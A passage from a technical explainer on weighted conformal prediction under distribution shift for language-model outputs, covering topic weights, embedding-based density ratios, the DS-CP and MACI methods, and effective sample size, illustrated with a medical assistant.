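To see why, let f_k(x) be the probability of prompt x within topic k. Summing over topics, the probability of x is the sum of q_k f_k(x) in deployment and the sum of p_k f_k(x) in calibration. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the sum of (q_k/p_k) × P(topic k | x), where P(topic k | x) is the probability under the calibration mix that x belongs to topic k.

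The same formula is reasonable for a question that really concerns two topics, such as one about taking ibuprofen with warfarin during pregnancy. The 60% is then the share of the question that concerns one of the topics, and the weight is a compromise that no longer follows from the derivation. If such questions are common and the model does badly on them, they should have their own topic.

Averaging the probabilities over the log seems a natural way to estimate the deployment shares, but it gives the wrong answer even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the calibration set. In the example, 24 of the 31 calibration prompts with the drug label are drug questions, so a calibrated classifier gives these prompts a 77% chance of being about drugs. It gives the others 6/69, or 9%. Over the log, the average is

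0.59 × 77% + 0.41 × 9% = 49%,

far below the true 70%. The probabilities rest on a calibration mix in which drug questions are less common, so they understate how likely a logged prompt is to be one.

A soft confusion matrix, whose entries are average probabilities instead of label counts, corrects this bias. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* includes both kinds of matrix, and *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) defines the soft kind in general terms. Drug questions receive an average drug probability of 63.7%, and general questions receive 15.6%. The same calculation as before, (49.2% − 15.6%)/(63.7% − 15.6%), gives 70%.

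The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the shares that make the logged prompts most probable. The usual algorithm is expectation maximisation. It starts from the calibration shares and adjusts each prompt's topic probabilities to suit the current estimate of the mix. It then averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the example, the estimated share of drug questions rises from 30% to 49%, 60%, 64% and eventually 70%. The estimated shares always stay between 0% and 100%.

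*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes maximum likelihood and the confusion matrix as the two leading methods that work from a classifier's outputs alone. It adds that maximum likelihood assumes reasonably accurate probabilities, a condition that later work rarely mentions. When the classifier is a language model that states how sure it is of a topic, the confusion matrix is safer because it uses measured errors rather than the model's stated confidence.

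### What a finite number of groups gains

Errors in estimated weights can reduce coverage. In 2021, Lei and Candès showed that, for any estimated weights, the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that this bound is much too high when the shift depends only on a finite number of groups.

Their method gives each calibration prompt in group k a mass of q_k/n_k, where n_k is the number of calibration prompts in that group. This is ordinary topic weighting without the mass at infinity, and it guarantees coverage of at least

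1 − α − max(q_k / n_k),

where the maximum runs over all groups that appear in the calibration set. For the medical assistant, the largest value is 0.70/300, so coverage is at least 89.77% for a target of 90%. The general bound requires weights that are independent of the calibration set. If the team estimated the calibration shares from a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, the expected loss under that bound would be about 1.2 percentage points, roughly five times as much.

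The proof compares a new drug question with the 300 in the calibration set. The 301 scores are exchangeable, so the new one can swap places with any of the others. Each swap changes only one of the scores used to compute the threshold. That score has a mass of 0.70/300, so the swap can shift the target quantile by at most that amount. Averaging over all swaps and groups gives the bound. The proof doesn't use the true calibration shares, so errors in estimating them don't affect the bound.

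The deployment shares usually come from a log. If the log contains m independent prompts with correct topic labels, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most a further 1/(m + 1), or 0.05 percentage points for 2,000 prompts. The theorem doesn't cover misclassified prompts. Bhattacharyya and Barber leave noisy group labels to future research, so their guarantee doesn't apply to shares estimated from a confusion matrix.

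A single small group can reduce coverage. In one simulation with a coverage target of 80%, one group had a single calibration case and all the others had 100. When there were only a few groups, coverage was about as poor as when every group had a single case. Bhattacharyya and Barber made this example as hard as possible by placing the small group's scores close to the threshold. They expect typical losses to depend more on the average group size.

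A team that wants the full 90% coverage can use the corrected version of the method, which replaces α with α − q_k/n_k for a new prompt in group k. For the medical assistant, the tolerated error rate becomes 9.77% for drug questions and 9.96% for general ones. The resulting thresholds are the 947th and 946th smallest calibration scores, as with the weighted method in the previous section. The correction requires the new prompt's topic, whereas the uncorrected method uses one threshold for every prompt.

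If a topic never occurs in the calibration set, the method places that topic's whole share of deployment prompts at an infinite score. Suppose 6% of users ask about doses for children and the team has no calibration prompts on this. With α = 0.1, the topic uses up 6 of the 10 percentage points of tolerated error, so the filter has to delete more claims on every topic. If the share were 12%, the threshold would be infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that this problem is unavoidable for numerical predictions, because any method that guarantees coverage for all distributions gives intervals of infinite expected length once unseen groups make up more than α of deployment.

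### Unknown subpopulations

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies the case where the deployment mix of groups, which it calls domains, is unknown. Two of its three algorithms use a domain classifier, which plays the same role as the topic classifier and needs domain labels for training. The paper proves coverage guarantees for both algorithms.

The third algorithm replaces domain labels with the similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A team that uses it doesn't have to choose a list of topics, but loses the guarantee that motivated conformal prediction, because no theorem supports the algorithm. The team has to rely on experiments to show that coverage holds.

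The paper's language experiment tests only this third algorithm. It uses short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and measures recall, the share of hallucinated (false) answers that the method catches. The paper plots the recall results but does not tabulate them, as its tables cover image models, so it gives no exact figure for how close recall came to its target.

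The size of the shift in this experiment is also unclear. The mixes come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, but its parameter is 0.1 in the text and 0.5 in the figure's caption. Smaller values give more lopsided mixes. With two domains, one would make up over 90% of the prompts in about 81% of draws at 0.1, but in only 41% at 0.5. The experiment shows that the similarity method can run on language-model answers, but it provides no evidence that the classifier-based algorithms work on text.

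### Few topics or many

A short list of topics gives stable weights. Each topic has many calibration prompts, so a few unusual scores can't move the threshold far. The confusion matrix is also easier to estimate, because two topics have only two error rates to measure, while 20 topics have 380. With 20 topics, 1,000 calibration prompts provide an average of only 50 examples per topic, and rarely used topics may have almost none.

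A longer list of topics matches the deployment mix more closely. If the team splits drug questions by the number of medicines, the topics have calibration shares of 70%, 24% and 6% and deployment shares of 30%, 35% and 35%. The weights are 0.43, 1.46 and 5.83. At the old threshold, the weighted calibration set has an error rate of 15%, the rate users experience, so the method raises the threshold. But the 60 prompts in the smallest topic carry 35% of the weight, and each counts almost 14 times as much as a general question. The largest value of q_k/n_k rises from 0.23 to 0.58 percentage points, and the threshold varies more from one calibration set to another.

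A topic with few calibration prompts is a problem only if it also has a large share of deployment. With 100 topics of equal deployment share and ten calibration prompts each, q_k/n_k is only 0.1 percentage points, because no single prompt has much influence. The general bound is far looser in this case. It allows a loss of order √(K/n) for K topics and n prompts, which does not shrink if K grows in proportion to n. A separate guarantee for each topic would be more demanding, because every topic would need enough calibration prompts of its own.

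Splitting a topic changes the result only if one part has become more common relative to the other and the two parts have different score distributions. If both parts have grown by the same factor, they get the same weight with or without the split. A team can therefore start with a few broad topics and split one only when the log shows that its contents have changed and the team has reason to expect the model to do worse on the part that has grown. Some changes, such as a gradual move towards longer and vaguer questions, don't correspond to topics. The team then has to estimate the ratio from the text of the prompts, for example with a classifier that distinguishes calibration prompts from deployment prompts.

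## Weights from text embeddings

When a shift doesn't follow topics, a team can estimate the density ratio from the text of the prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the team trains a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from deployment prompts by their vectors. The team then computes the weights from the classifier's probabilities. This method doesn't require a list of topics or newly checked answers.

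### From embeddings to weights

The embedding model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" should be near "Is Advil safe with blood thinners?" The model can be small and unrelated to the assistant.

The team embeds a set of prompts from the calibration source and a set from the deployment log, labels the first set 0 and the second 1, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector. This is the source-target classifier. Let p(z) be its probability that a prompt with embedding z came from deployment. With n_0 calibration prompts and n_1 deployment prompts in the training data, Bayes' rule gives

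p(z) / (1 − p(z)) = (n_1 / n_0) × w(z),

where w(z) is the density ratio of the embeddings. The weight is therefore the classifier's odds, corrected for the sizes of the two sets:

w(z) = p(z) / (1 − p(z)) × n_0 / n_1.

Suppose the training data contain 2,000 calibration prompts and 500 deployment prompts, and the classifier gives one prompt a 0.4 probability of coming from deployment. The odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and multiplying by 2,000/500 = 4 gives a weight of 2.67. Prompts like this one are 2.67 times as common in deployment as in calibration, even though the classifier gives this one a 0.6 probability of coming from the calibration set. A prompt equally common in both would get a probability of 500/2,500 = 0.2 and a weight of 1.

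The size correction multiplies every weight by the same constant, so it doesn't change the threshold, but it lets the team check the weights. Correct weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, so an average of 0.3 or 3 suggests that the classifier's probabilities are wrong. If the training software already balances the two classes, the team should leave the correction out.

A classifier can be accurate and still give poor weights, because odds are very sensitive to errors in probabilities near 1. Raising a probability from 0.40 to 0.41 increases the weight by 4%, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles it. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that where calibration data are scarce and deployment data are common, a small error in the probability can cause a huge error in the weight.

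### Separate prompts for the classifier

The classifier should be trained on different prompts from the 1,000 that set the threshold. A flexible classifier can memorise its training examples and give every calibration prompt it has seen a probability near 0 of coming from deployment, even one that closely resembles the deployment prompts. A new prompt that was not in the training data then gets too large a weight by comparison, which puts too much mass at infinity. In methods that base the mass at infinity on the calibration weights, if memorisation shrinks all those weights to about the same small value, that value cancels and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction without any warning.

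Separate prompts for training the classifier are easy to get because they don't need checked answers. If the team drew its 1,000 calibration prompts from a larger archive, it can train the classifier on the rest. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) uses held-out inputs this way, and its analysis of estimated weights assumes them. A team without spare prompts can divide the calibration set into, say, five parts and compute the weights for each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

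The advice for topic proportions was the opposite, since shares counted in the calibration set itself gave better coverage than shares from another sample. The advice differs because a classifier with hundreds of inputs can memorise individual prompts by giving each its own weight, whereas a topic count gives all prompts in a topic the same weight.

Some published experiments train the classifier on the same cases they use for calibration. Tibshirani and colleagues did this with the airfoil data, which has only five measurements per case. Lin and colleagues did it with 384-dimensional embeddings, and also trained their classifier on the test prompts. They restricted it to 50 shallow decision trees with strong penalties on complexity, which limits memorisation but does not rule it out.

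### When an embedding is enough

The proof of the weighted guarantee imagined a bag of cards, each with a prompt and its score. Now let each card show the embedding z instead of the prompt. The probability of a card is P(z)P(s | z) in calibration and P′(z)P′(s | z) in deployment, so the ratio of the two is

w(z) × P′(s | z) / P(s | z).

If the second factor equals 1, the rest of the proof is unchanged and the weights w(z) give exact coverage. The condition is therefore that scores have the same distribution in both sets, given the embedding.

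Covariate shift in the prompts does not guarantee this. Where several prompts share an embedding, P(s | z) is an average over them:

P(s | z) = the sum of P(s | x) × P(x | z) over all prompts x with embedding z.

Covariate shift keeps P(s | x) fixed but allows P(x | z), the mix of prompts behind an embedding, to change. P(s | z) stays fixed if this mix does, or if all prompts with the same embedding have the same score distribution. When neither is true, a pure covariate shift in the prompts becomes a conditional shift in the embeddings, which is one of the two sources of error in the bounds of Lou and Luo.

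Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case where the weights can be computed from a much smaller variable than the full input. Suppose a model predicts life expectancy from genetic measurements, and the test population differs from the calibration population only in its mix of ancestries. The weights then require only the density ratio for ancestry, which is far easier to estimate than the ratio for all the genetic data.

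A classifier cannot learn a separate ratio for every embedding, so it gives similar embeddings similar weights. In practice, the condition therefore has to hold among all prompts that the classifier treats alike, not just among those with identical embeddings, which different prompts rarely have. In the previous section's example, if the classifier gives questions about two medicines the same weight as those about three or more, the weighted calibration set again has an error rate of 13% on drug questions, while users experience 20.5%.

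Embeddings don't provide a list of topics to split, but the team can check whether the weighted calibration set matches the log on features that need no labels, such as the number of medicines named, prompt length or the model's average confidence. If the weights are correct, the averages of these features should agree apart from sampling noise.

An embedding can also capture irrelevant differences between prompts. If the hospital's app adds the same header to every question, the classifier can separate the two sets by the header alone, and no calibration prompt looks like a deployment prompt, even if the header has no effect on the assistant's errors. The team should remove such text before embedding, provided it has checked that the model's answers don't depend on it.

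The embedded input has to include any text that affects the answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies an attack in which the questions stay the same but the model also reads a transcript from its peers that puts pressure on its answer. A ratio based on the questions alone is 1 for every question, so weighting changes nothing. Adding the transcript to the input turns the change into a covariate shift. However, the attacker can rewrite the transcript after seeing the team's weights, so there is no fixed deployment distribution to estimate. For the medical assistant, the input should include any system prompt, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation.

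### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

Lin and colleagues presented a version of this procedure for language models at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Their method, Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction (DS-CP), takes a labelled calibration set and a batch of unlabelled deployment prompts:

1. Embed both sets of prompts with the same embedding model.
2. Train a source-target classifier on the embeddings, and convert its odds into a weight ŵ_i for each calibration prompt.
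3. Set λ to the largest of these calibration weights.
4. Compute the score of each calibration prompt.
5. Put a mass of ŵ_i / (ŵ_1 + … + ŵ_n + λ) on score i and a mass of λ / (ŵ_1 + … + ŵ_n + λ) at infinity. Take the weighted quantile at 1 − α as the threshold.

The main change is in step 3, where DS-CP replaces the new prompt's own weight with λ, which depends only on the calibration prompts. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, the new prompt's weight can be far larger than any calibration weight, which makes the standard threshold infinite. With λ, all prompts in the batch share one threshold. If the weights are all 1, λ is also 1 and DS-CP is the same as ordinary conformal prediction.

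In the miniature example with ten scores, the largest weight is 5, so λ is 5 and the total is 27. With α = 0.3, DS-CP gives every new prompt the threshold of 0.90 that the standard method used only for drug questions. If a user asked an unusual question with a weight of 20, the standard method would put 20/42, or 48%, of the mass at infinity. Its threshold would then be infinite, while DS-CP would still use 0.90.

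Using the largest weight for every prompt is safe, as the second section showed, but only if no deployment prompt can have a larger one. The largest weight in the calibration set may be too small, as it is for the unusual question, and then the exact guarantee no longer applies.

### What the bounds guarantee

Lin and colleagues prove a different guarantee, which holds for any weights computed from the prompts without the deployment labels. Let π_i be the mass on calibration score i and π_∞ the mass at infinity. If λ is at least as large as every calibration weight, then

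coverage ≥ 1 − α − the sum over i of E[π_i × TV(S^i, S)].

Here S is the list of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and S^i is the same list with the new score and calibration score i swapped. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. In the theorem, both distributions are conditional on the weights.

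The proof swaps the new score into one of the n + 1 positions, chosen at random with probabilities given by the masses. Because λ is at least as large as every calibration weight, the 1 − α quantile of the swapped list is never above the threshold, so a new score that exceeds the threshold also exceeds this quantile. At most a share α of a list's mass can lie above its 1 − α quantile, so if swapping did not change the distribution of the scores, the probability of an error would be at most α. The total variation term accounts for the change in distribution that swapping causes.

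The upper bound has the same form. If there are no ties,

coverage < 1 − α + E[π_∞] + the sum over i of E[π_i × TV(S^i, S)].

The extra term E[π_∞] is the price of the mass at infinity, which grows when a few calibration prompts have most of the weight.

The DS-CP lower bound is weaker than the exact guarantee for a known density ratio. With a known ratio, coverage is at least 1 − α under any covariate shift, while the total variation term in the DS-CP bound can remain large. In the medical assistant example, the true weights are 0.43 and 2.33, so λ is 2.33, the largest weight any of its prompts can have. The exact theorem therefore applies and guarantees 90% coverage.

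For the DS-CP bound, consider the event that a score exceeds the old unweighted threshold. Its probability is 4% for a general calibration question, 24% for a drug calibration question and 18% for a new deployment prompt. The total variation distance is at least the difference in these probabilities, which is 14 points for general questions and 6 points for drug questions. General questions have about 30% of the mass and drug questions 70%, so the term is at least

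0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 points.

The bound then guarantees at most 81.6% coverage for a threshold whose true coverage is at least 90%. The same calculation for equal weights compares 10% with 18% and gives a guarantee of at most 82%. If the topics' scores differ only in how often they exceed this threshold, both figures are exact, and the correct weights give a slightly weaker guarantee than equal weights.

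This happens because the bound compares each calibration score separately with the new one, whereas correct weights make the calibration scores as a group match the deployment distribution. The term is zero only if every calibration prompt with a positive weight has the same score distribution as a new deployment prompt.

Two further theorems express the term through embeddings. If each score depends only on its own prompt's embedding, the term is at most twice the weighted average distance between the score distributions at the calibration embeddings and at the new one. If, in addition, the score distribution changes by at most L per unit of distance in the embedding space, and follows the same rule in both sets, the loss of coverage is at most

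2L × the weighted average distance between the calibration embeddings and the new embedding.

The common-rule requirement is the embedding condition from above, under which the true ratio would give exact coverage. The DS-CP bound still subtracts a positive amount in this case, but it also applies to inaccurate weights, which the exact theorem does not. A team can't calculate the bound for its own deployment, because the distances between score distributions depend on answers that nobody has checked.

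### The MMLU experiment

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU with 10,000 questions in 17 subjects and six answer options per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs. The 16 language models are older open models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Falcon and Gemma-7B. The score is the usual one for multiple-choice questions, and the coverage target is 90%. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per question. The classifier is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers did not tune its settings.

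With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some subject pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half of the pairs. DS-CP raised the median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target. It also returned more options per question, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. A second scoring rule, which adds up the probabilities of the options that the model ranks above the correct one, gave similar results. The paper presents the results mainly as plots and gives no average gain in percentage points.

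A subject has only about 590 questions on average. With calibration and test sets of this size, coverage in a single pair would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points even without a shift, so small shortfalls in individual pairs could be due to chance. The classifier also must learn a ratio over 384 dimensions from about 1,200 examples.

These shifts are more extreme than those in most deployments. When all the calibration questions come from one subject and all the test questions from another, the two sets may hardly overlap, and a density ratio may not exist. Topic weights would give an infinite threshold, because the deployment topic never occurs in calibration. The experiment therefore tests whether similarity between embeddings can help across subjects, not how well DS-CP estimates a ratio when only the proportions of familiar questions change, as with the medical assistant.

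Changing the embedding model or the classifier made little difference. Lin and colleagues compared three embedding models (MiniLM, MPNet and E5) and three classifiers (XGBoost, a small neural network and logistic regression). In every case, coverage was above the target for most subject pairs, and set sizes were similar. A team can reasonably start with any of these. All three embedding models are general-purpose, however, and the comparison doesn't include features chosen to reflect question difficulty.

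### Reweighting or extra mass at infinity

DS-CP gives the calibration scores unequal weights and usually puts more mass at infinity than the 1/(n + 1) of ordinary conformal prediction. The extra mass alone raises the threshold and so increases coverage, even if the weights are poor.

The effect can be large. Suppose the medical assistant's classifier mistakenly gives one calibration prompt a weight of 50 and the other 999 equal weights, so that all the weights sum to 1,000. The mass at infinity is then 50/1,050, or 4.8%, and the threshold rises from the 901st smallest score to at least the 943rd. Correct reweighting raised it to the 947th. Coverage measured on the new mix of questions would therefore be close to 90%, even though these weights contain no information about the shift.

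Lin and colleagues tested λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times the largest calibration weight. Coverage never fell as λ rose, and the answer sets grew. With a factor below 1, the method could miss the coverage target for subject pairs with a large shift, while raising the factor above 1 improved coverage little and enlarged the sets quickly. They recommend a factor of 1, the smallest that always satisfies the condition of their theorems.

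When the factor is 0, there is no mass at infinity, so any gain over ordinary conformal prediction must come from the weights. The discussion of these results does not report whether there was such a gain. But reweighting alone was not enough for the harder pairs, so the mass at infinity accounts for part of the improvement.

The paper also shows that DS-CP does not simply enlarge every answer set uniformly. For nearly all models, coverage rose most for the subject pairs where ordinary conformal prediction fell furthest short, and barely changed where coverage was already adequate. But a larger shift tends to make the weights more uneven, which increases the largest weight relative to the total and so puts more mass at infinity. The threshold could therefore rise most under the largest shifts even if the weights were attached to the wrong prompts.

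A team can separate the two effects by randomly shuffling the weights among the calibration prompts. This leaves λ and the mass at infinity unchanged but breaks the link between each prompt and its weight. The test needs labelled prompts from a second source, such as another hospital department, to stand in for deployment. If the average coverage over many shuffles is nearly the same as the coverage with the real weights, the reweighting has contributed little. Lin and colleagues' ablations do not include this comparison.

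### Using the model's own confidence

The weights only need to account for differences between prompts that affect the scores, so a short summary of the model's confidence could replace the text embedding. Meghrazi and Li tested this idea on images, using backward conformal prediction, a variant that fixes the number of answers in a set and estimates how often the set misses the correct one. For each image, they sorted the model's scores for all candidate labels, which doesn't require knowing the true label, and trained the source-target classifier on the sorted list.

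In one experiment, the calibration set was clean photographs and the test set was corrupted versions of other photographs. Weights from sorted scores gave a more accurate estimate of the miss rate than weights from the image model's embeddings in 71 of 90 combinations of model, corruption and set size. For one of the two models, with a single answer per image and enough overlap between clean and corrupted embeddings, the true miss rate averaged 23.6%. In those cases, the estimate was off by an average of 14.7 percentage points without weights, 8.2 with embedding weights and 4.7 with score weights.

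Meghrazi and Li split the long-run error of the estimate into two parts. One comes from estimating the density ratio of the chosen representation. The other arises if inputs with the same representation are harder in deployment than in calibration, which violates the condition derived above. A short list of scores makes the ratio easier to estimate, but it can't show that the model is wrong more often at the same level of confidence. For the medical assistant, this would happen if the model were equally confident about questions on two medicines and on five, but wrong more often on those about five. Score weights still underestimated the miss rate in 62 of the 90 combinations.

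The first part of the error depends only on the share of the total weight on missed cases, so a classifier that is better on average can give a worse estimate. In an experiment that classified dried beans from 16 measurements, Meghrazi and Li shifted the test set towards beans that were hard for the model to classify. Recalibrating the classifier's probabilities made the weights more accurate on average but increased the underestimate of the miss rate from 8.1 to 12.1 percentage points, when the true rate was 27.4%. A claim filter is sensitive in the same way, because its threshold depends on how much weight lies on the highest scores.

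*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* applies a similar idea to text in one experiment. Its method, MACI, filters claims using combined confidence estimates from three language models and a separate threshold for each group of answers. The experiment uses MedLFQA, a benchmark of medical questions with long answers, and has the same shift from easy to hard cases described in the first section.

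The density-ratio variant, MACI-DRE, uses a logistic regression on four features, rather than text embeddings, as its source-target classifier. The features are prompt length, response length, and the mean and standard deviation of the claims' confidence scores under SelfCheck, a method that compares several sampled answers. MACI-DRE then resamples the calibration set with replacement, keeping its size the same and using probabilities proportional to the weights, and runs the ordinary method on the result. The table gives coverage, with the share of claims kept in brackets, for three groups of answers with different estimated risks of false claims.

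| Target coverage | Risk group | MACI | MACI-DRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 68% (83%) | 76% (72%) |
| 80% | Medium | 65% (77%) | 84% (56%) |
| 80% | High | 77% (62%) | 75% (67%) |
| 90% | Low | 85% (57%) | 93% (35%) |
| 90% | Medium | 82% (55%) | 94% (27%) |
| 90% | High | 88% (39%) | 89% (38%) |
| 95% | Low | 94% (34%) | 95% (29%) |
| 95% | Medium | 87% (42%) | 96% (19%) |
| 95% | High | 92% (27%) | 93% (28%) |

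Coverage is below the target in all nine rows without weights and in four with them. Weighting also reduces the average distance from the target from 6.3 to 2.7 percentage points. But for high-risk answers at the 80% target, it lowers coverage from 77% to 75%.

The paper describes the share of claims kept as comparable, which is true only of the high-risk group. For medium-risk answers at the 90% target, weighting cuts the share from 55% to 27%. Some loss is unavoidable, because the unweighted filter kept more claims than its target allowed. But the weighted filter also deleted claims it could have kept, since its coverage of 94% is four points above the target.

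The experiment favoured these features because the researchers created the shift by ranking answers on their mean SelfCheck score, which is also one of the classifier's inputs. The features therefore contain nearly everything that distinguishes the two pools, and the condition on the representation holds almost by construction. A real change in users would rarely follow a measured feature so closely. No study in this group compares text embeddings with confidence summaries on the same language-model answers, so the only direct evidence that confidence summaries work better comes from images.

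Unlike direct weighting, resampling can also repeat an example with a large weight many times in the new calibration set, and the ordinary method treats each copy as separate evidence. It therefore reserves almost no mass at infinity, even when few distinct examples remain. This matters here because the two pools differ greatly. Given one random answer from each, the classifier ranks the test answer as more test-like 94% of the time. The calibration pool therefore contains few answers like those in the test pool, and the size of the resampled set does not show how few.

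## When few calibration prompts carry the weight

Suppose only five of the medical assistant's 1,000 calibration prompts concern drug interactions, and drug questions then grow to 70% of the traffic. The team knows both proportions exactly, so the weighted guarantee holds. But each drug prompt now has a weight of 70%/0.5% = 140, which is 14% of the total weight. Because 14% exceeds α = 0.1, the threshold for every user must be at least as high as the highest of the five drug prompts' scores. A strong shift leaves few relevant checked answers, and knowing the density ratio exactly doesn't make up for the shortage.

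### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

To see where it comes from, fix a threshold and let Y_i be 1 if calibration score i exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The weighted error rate is the sum of w_i Y_i divided by the sum of the weights. If the Y_i are independent and all have variance σ², the weighted error rate has variance

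σ² × (w_1² + … + w_n²) / (w_1 + … + w_n)² = σ²/n_eff.

The weighted average has the same variance as an ordinary average over n_eff prompts. The value of n_eff ranges from 1, when one prompt has all the weight, to n, when all the weights are equal.

For a large calibration set, n_eff depends on n and on how far apart the two prompt distributions are. The average weight approaches 1, and the average squared weight approaches its expected value, E[w²], over calibration prompts. The chi-squared divergence between the distributions is χ² = E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 1, so

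n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives this derivation for importance sampling, the general technique of estimating averages under one distribution using samples from another.

With topic weights, E[w²] is the sum of q_k²/p_k over topics, where p_k and q_k are the calibration and deployment shares of topic k. For the original medical assistant this is 0.3²/0.7 + 0.7²/0.3 = 1.76, so its 1,000 calibration prompts have an effective sample size of 568. The table shows what happens with fewer drug questions in calibration, while deployment stays at 30% general and 70% drug questions.

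| Calibration prompts (general/drug) | Weight of a drug prompt | 1 + χ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700/300 | 2.33 | 1.76 | 568 |
| 980/20 | 35 | 24.6 | 41 |
| 995/5 | 140 | 98.1 | 10 |

Tibshirani and colleagues checked the formula on the airfoil data, where they knew the true ratio. In each trial they also ran the unweighted method on unshifted test cases, using a random subsample of the calibration set equal in size to the effective sample. Its coverage varied across trials almost exactly as much as the weighted method's coverage did on shifted cases, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

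The formula doesn't use the scores, however, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that it can't fully predict accuracy for any particular quantity. At the weighted threshold from the second section, 2% of general questions and 13% of drug questions had errors. An effective size of 568 implies that the weighted error rate there has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, but the actual figure is 1.4 because most errors fall on the prompts with large weights.

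Pournaderi considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of calibration prompts and about 1% of deployment prompts, with a density ratio of 21. Since χ² is only 0.2, the effective sample size, n/(1 + χ²), is 83% of n. But if the scores near the top come from this subgroup, the threshold is far less stable than that size suggests. Pournaderi's bounds therefore divide n by the average density ratio over the fraction α of deployment where the ratio is largest. With α = 0.05, this average is 5.2, compared with 1.2 for 1 + χ².

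Better threshold rules can't avoid the loss. Pournaderi also proves that, for any covariate shift and any threshold rule, some score distribution makes coverage deviate from the target by an amount of order

√((1 + χ²) α(1 − α) / n).

### Small shifts in many dimensions

With embeddings, the effective size can collapse even if no single coordinate has moved much. Suppose one coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in calibration, and its mean moves to δ in deployment. The density ratio is w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2), and

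E[w²] = exp(−δ²) × E[exp(2δx)] = exp(−δ²) × exp(2δ²) = exp(δ²).

For independent coordinates the ratios multiply, so E[w²] = exp(d), where d is the sum of the squared shifts. This gives

n_eff ≈ n × exp(−d).

Lin and colleagues used embeddings with 384 coordinates in their MMLU experiment. The table below shows how equal shifts in all 384 would affect 5,000 calibration prompts if the coordinates were independent. The last column gives the chance that the best possible classifier ranks a random deployment prompt as more deployment-like than a random calibration prompt.

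| Shift per coordinate, in standard deviations | d | Effective sample size | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | about 1,900 | 76% |
| 0.10 | 3.84 | 107 | 92% |
| 0.15 | 8.64 | 0.9 | 98% |

The coordinates of real embeddings are correlated, so the same shift per coordinate could give a different d. The ranking column is easier to compare with real data. In the MACI-DRE experiment on medical answers, the classifier ranked the test answer as more test-like 94% of the time. If that shift had this Gaussian form, d would be about 4.8 and the effective size would be less than 1% of the calibration set.

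The sample formula would not reveal the case in the last row of the table. It never falls below 1, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares, and in practice it would typically give about 30. It uses only the weights of calibration prompts, and the largest weights belong to prompts so rare in calibration that 5,000 draws usually include none of them. About a quarter of deployment prompts would typically have a larger weight than any calibration prompt. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* describes a sample estimate of 1 + χ² well above n as a warning sign, but this estimate can't exceed n, because it equals n/n_eff and the formula's n_eff is at least 1.

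The deployment log provides a better check. As Pournaderi notes, the average squared weight over the calibration distribution equals the average weight over deployment. For the medical assistant, the deployment average is 0.3 × 0.43 + 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.76, as before. The team can therefore scale the weights to average 1 over the calibration set and divide n by the average weight of the logged prompts. With a shift of 0.15 and the exact ratio, 5,000 logged prompts would typically give an effective size close to 1. If the effective size from the log is far below that from the sample formula, the calibration set probably lacks the prompts that matter most.

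Collecting more calibration prompts of the same kind helps only slowly. At a shift of 0.15, each effective prompt requires exp(8.64), or about 5,650, real ones. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) bounds the mean squared error of a weighted average by a multiple of (1 + χ²)/n, and notes that the bound is useful only if n is at least 1 + χ².

The required sample is smaller when the shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log density ratio over deployment prompts. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, a sample of about exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient. For the Gaussian shift, KL is d/2 = 4.32, which gives only 75 prompts. This is a rough guide, because the result locates the required size on a logarithmic scale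 and the log weights have a standard deviation of 2.9, which corresponds to a factor of 19 in the weights. *Importance Sampling* (2015) reports that the required sample grows linearly with χ² and exponentially with KL.

A coarser description of the prompts is often more practical. Replacing an embedding with a summary of it, such as a topic, never increases χ². In the earlier example, splitting drug questions by the number of medicines restores coverage but lowers the effective size from 568 to 373. Correcting for a shift in coordinates unrelated to the model's errors also lowers the effective size, but without improving coverage.

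### How much mass goes to infinity

When a few prompts have most of the weight, the mass at infinity also grows. Lin and colleagues derive bounds on this mass for DS-CP, which gives every new prompt the largest calibration weight. Let S be the sum of the calibration weights, Q the sum of their squares and M the largest weight. The mass at infinity is then M/(S + M), and n_eff = S²/Q.

No weight exceeds M, so Q is at most M × S. This makes n_eff at least S/M, or M/S at least 1/n_eff. In the other direction, Q includes M² as one of its terms, so n_eff is at most (S/M)², and M/S is at most 1/√n_eff. Since M/(S + M) rises with M/S,

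1/(n_eff + 1) ≤ mass at infinity ≤ 1/(√n_eff + 1).

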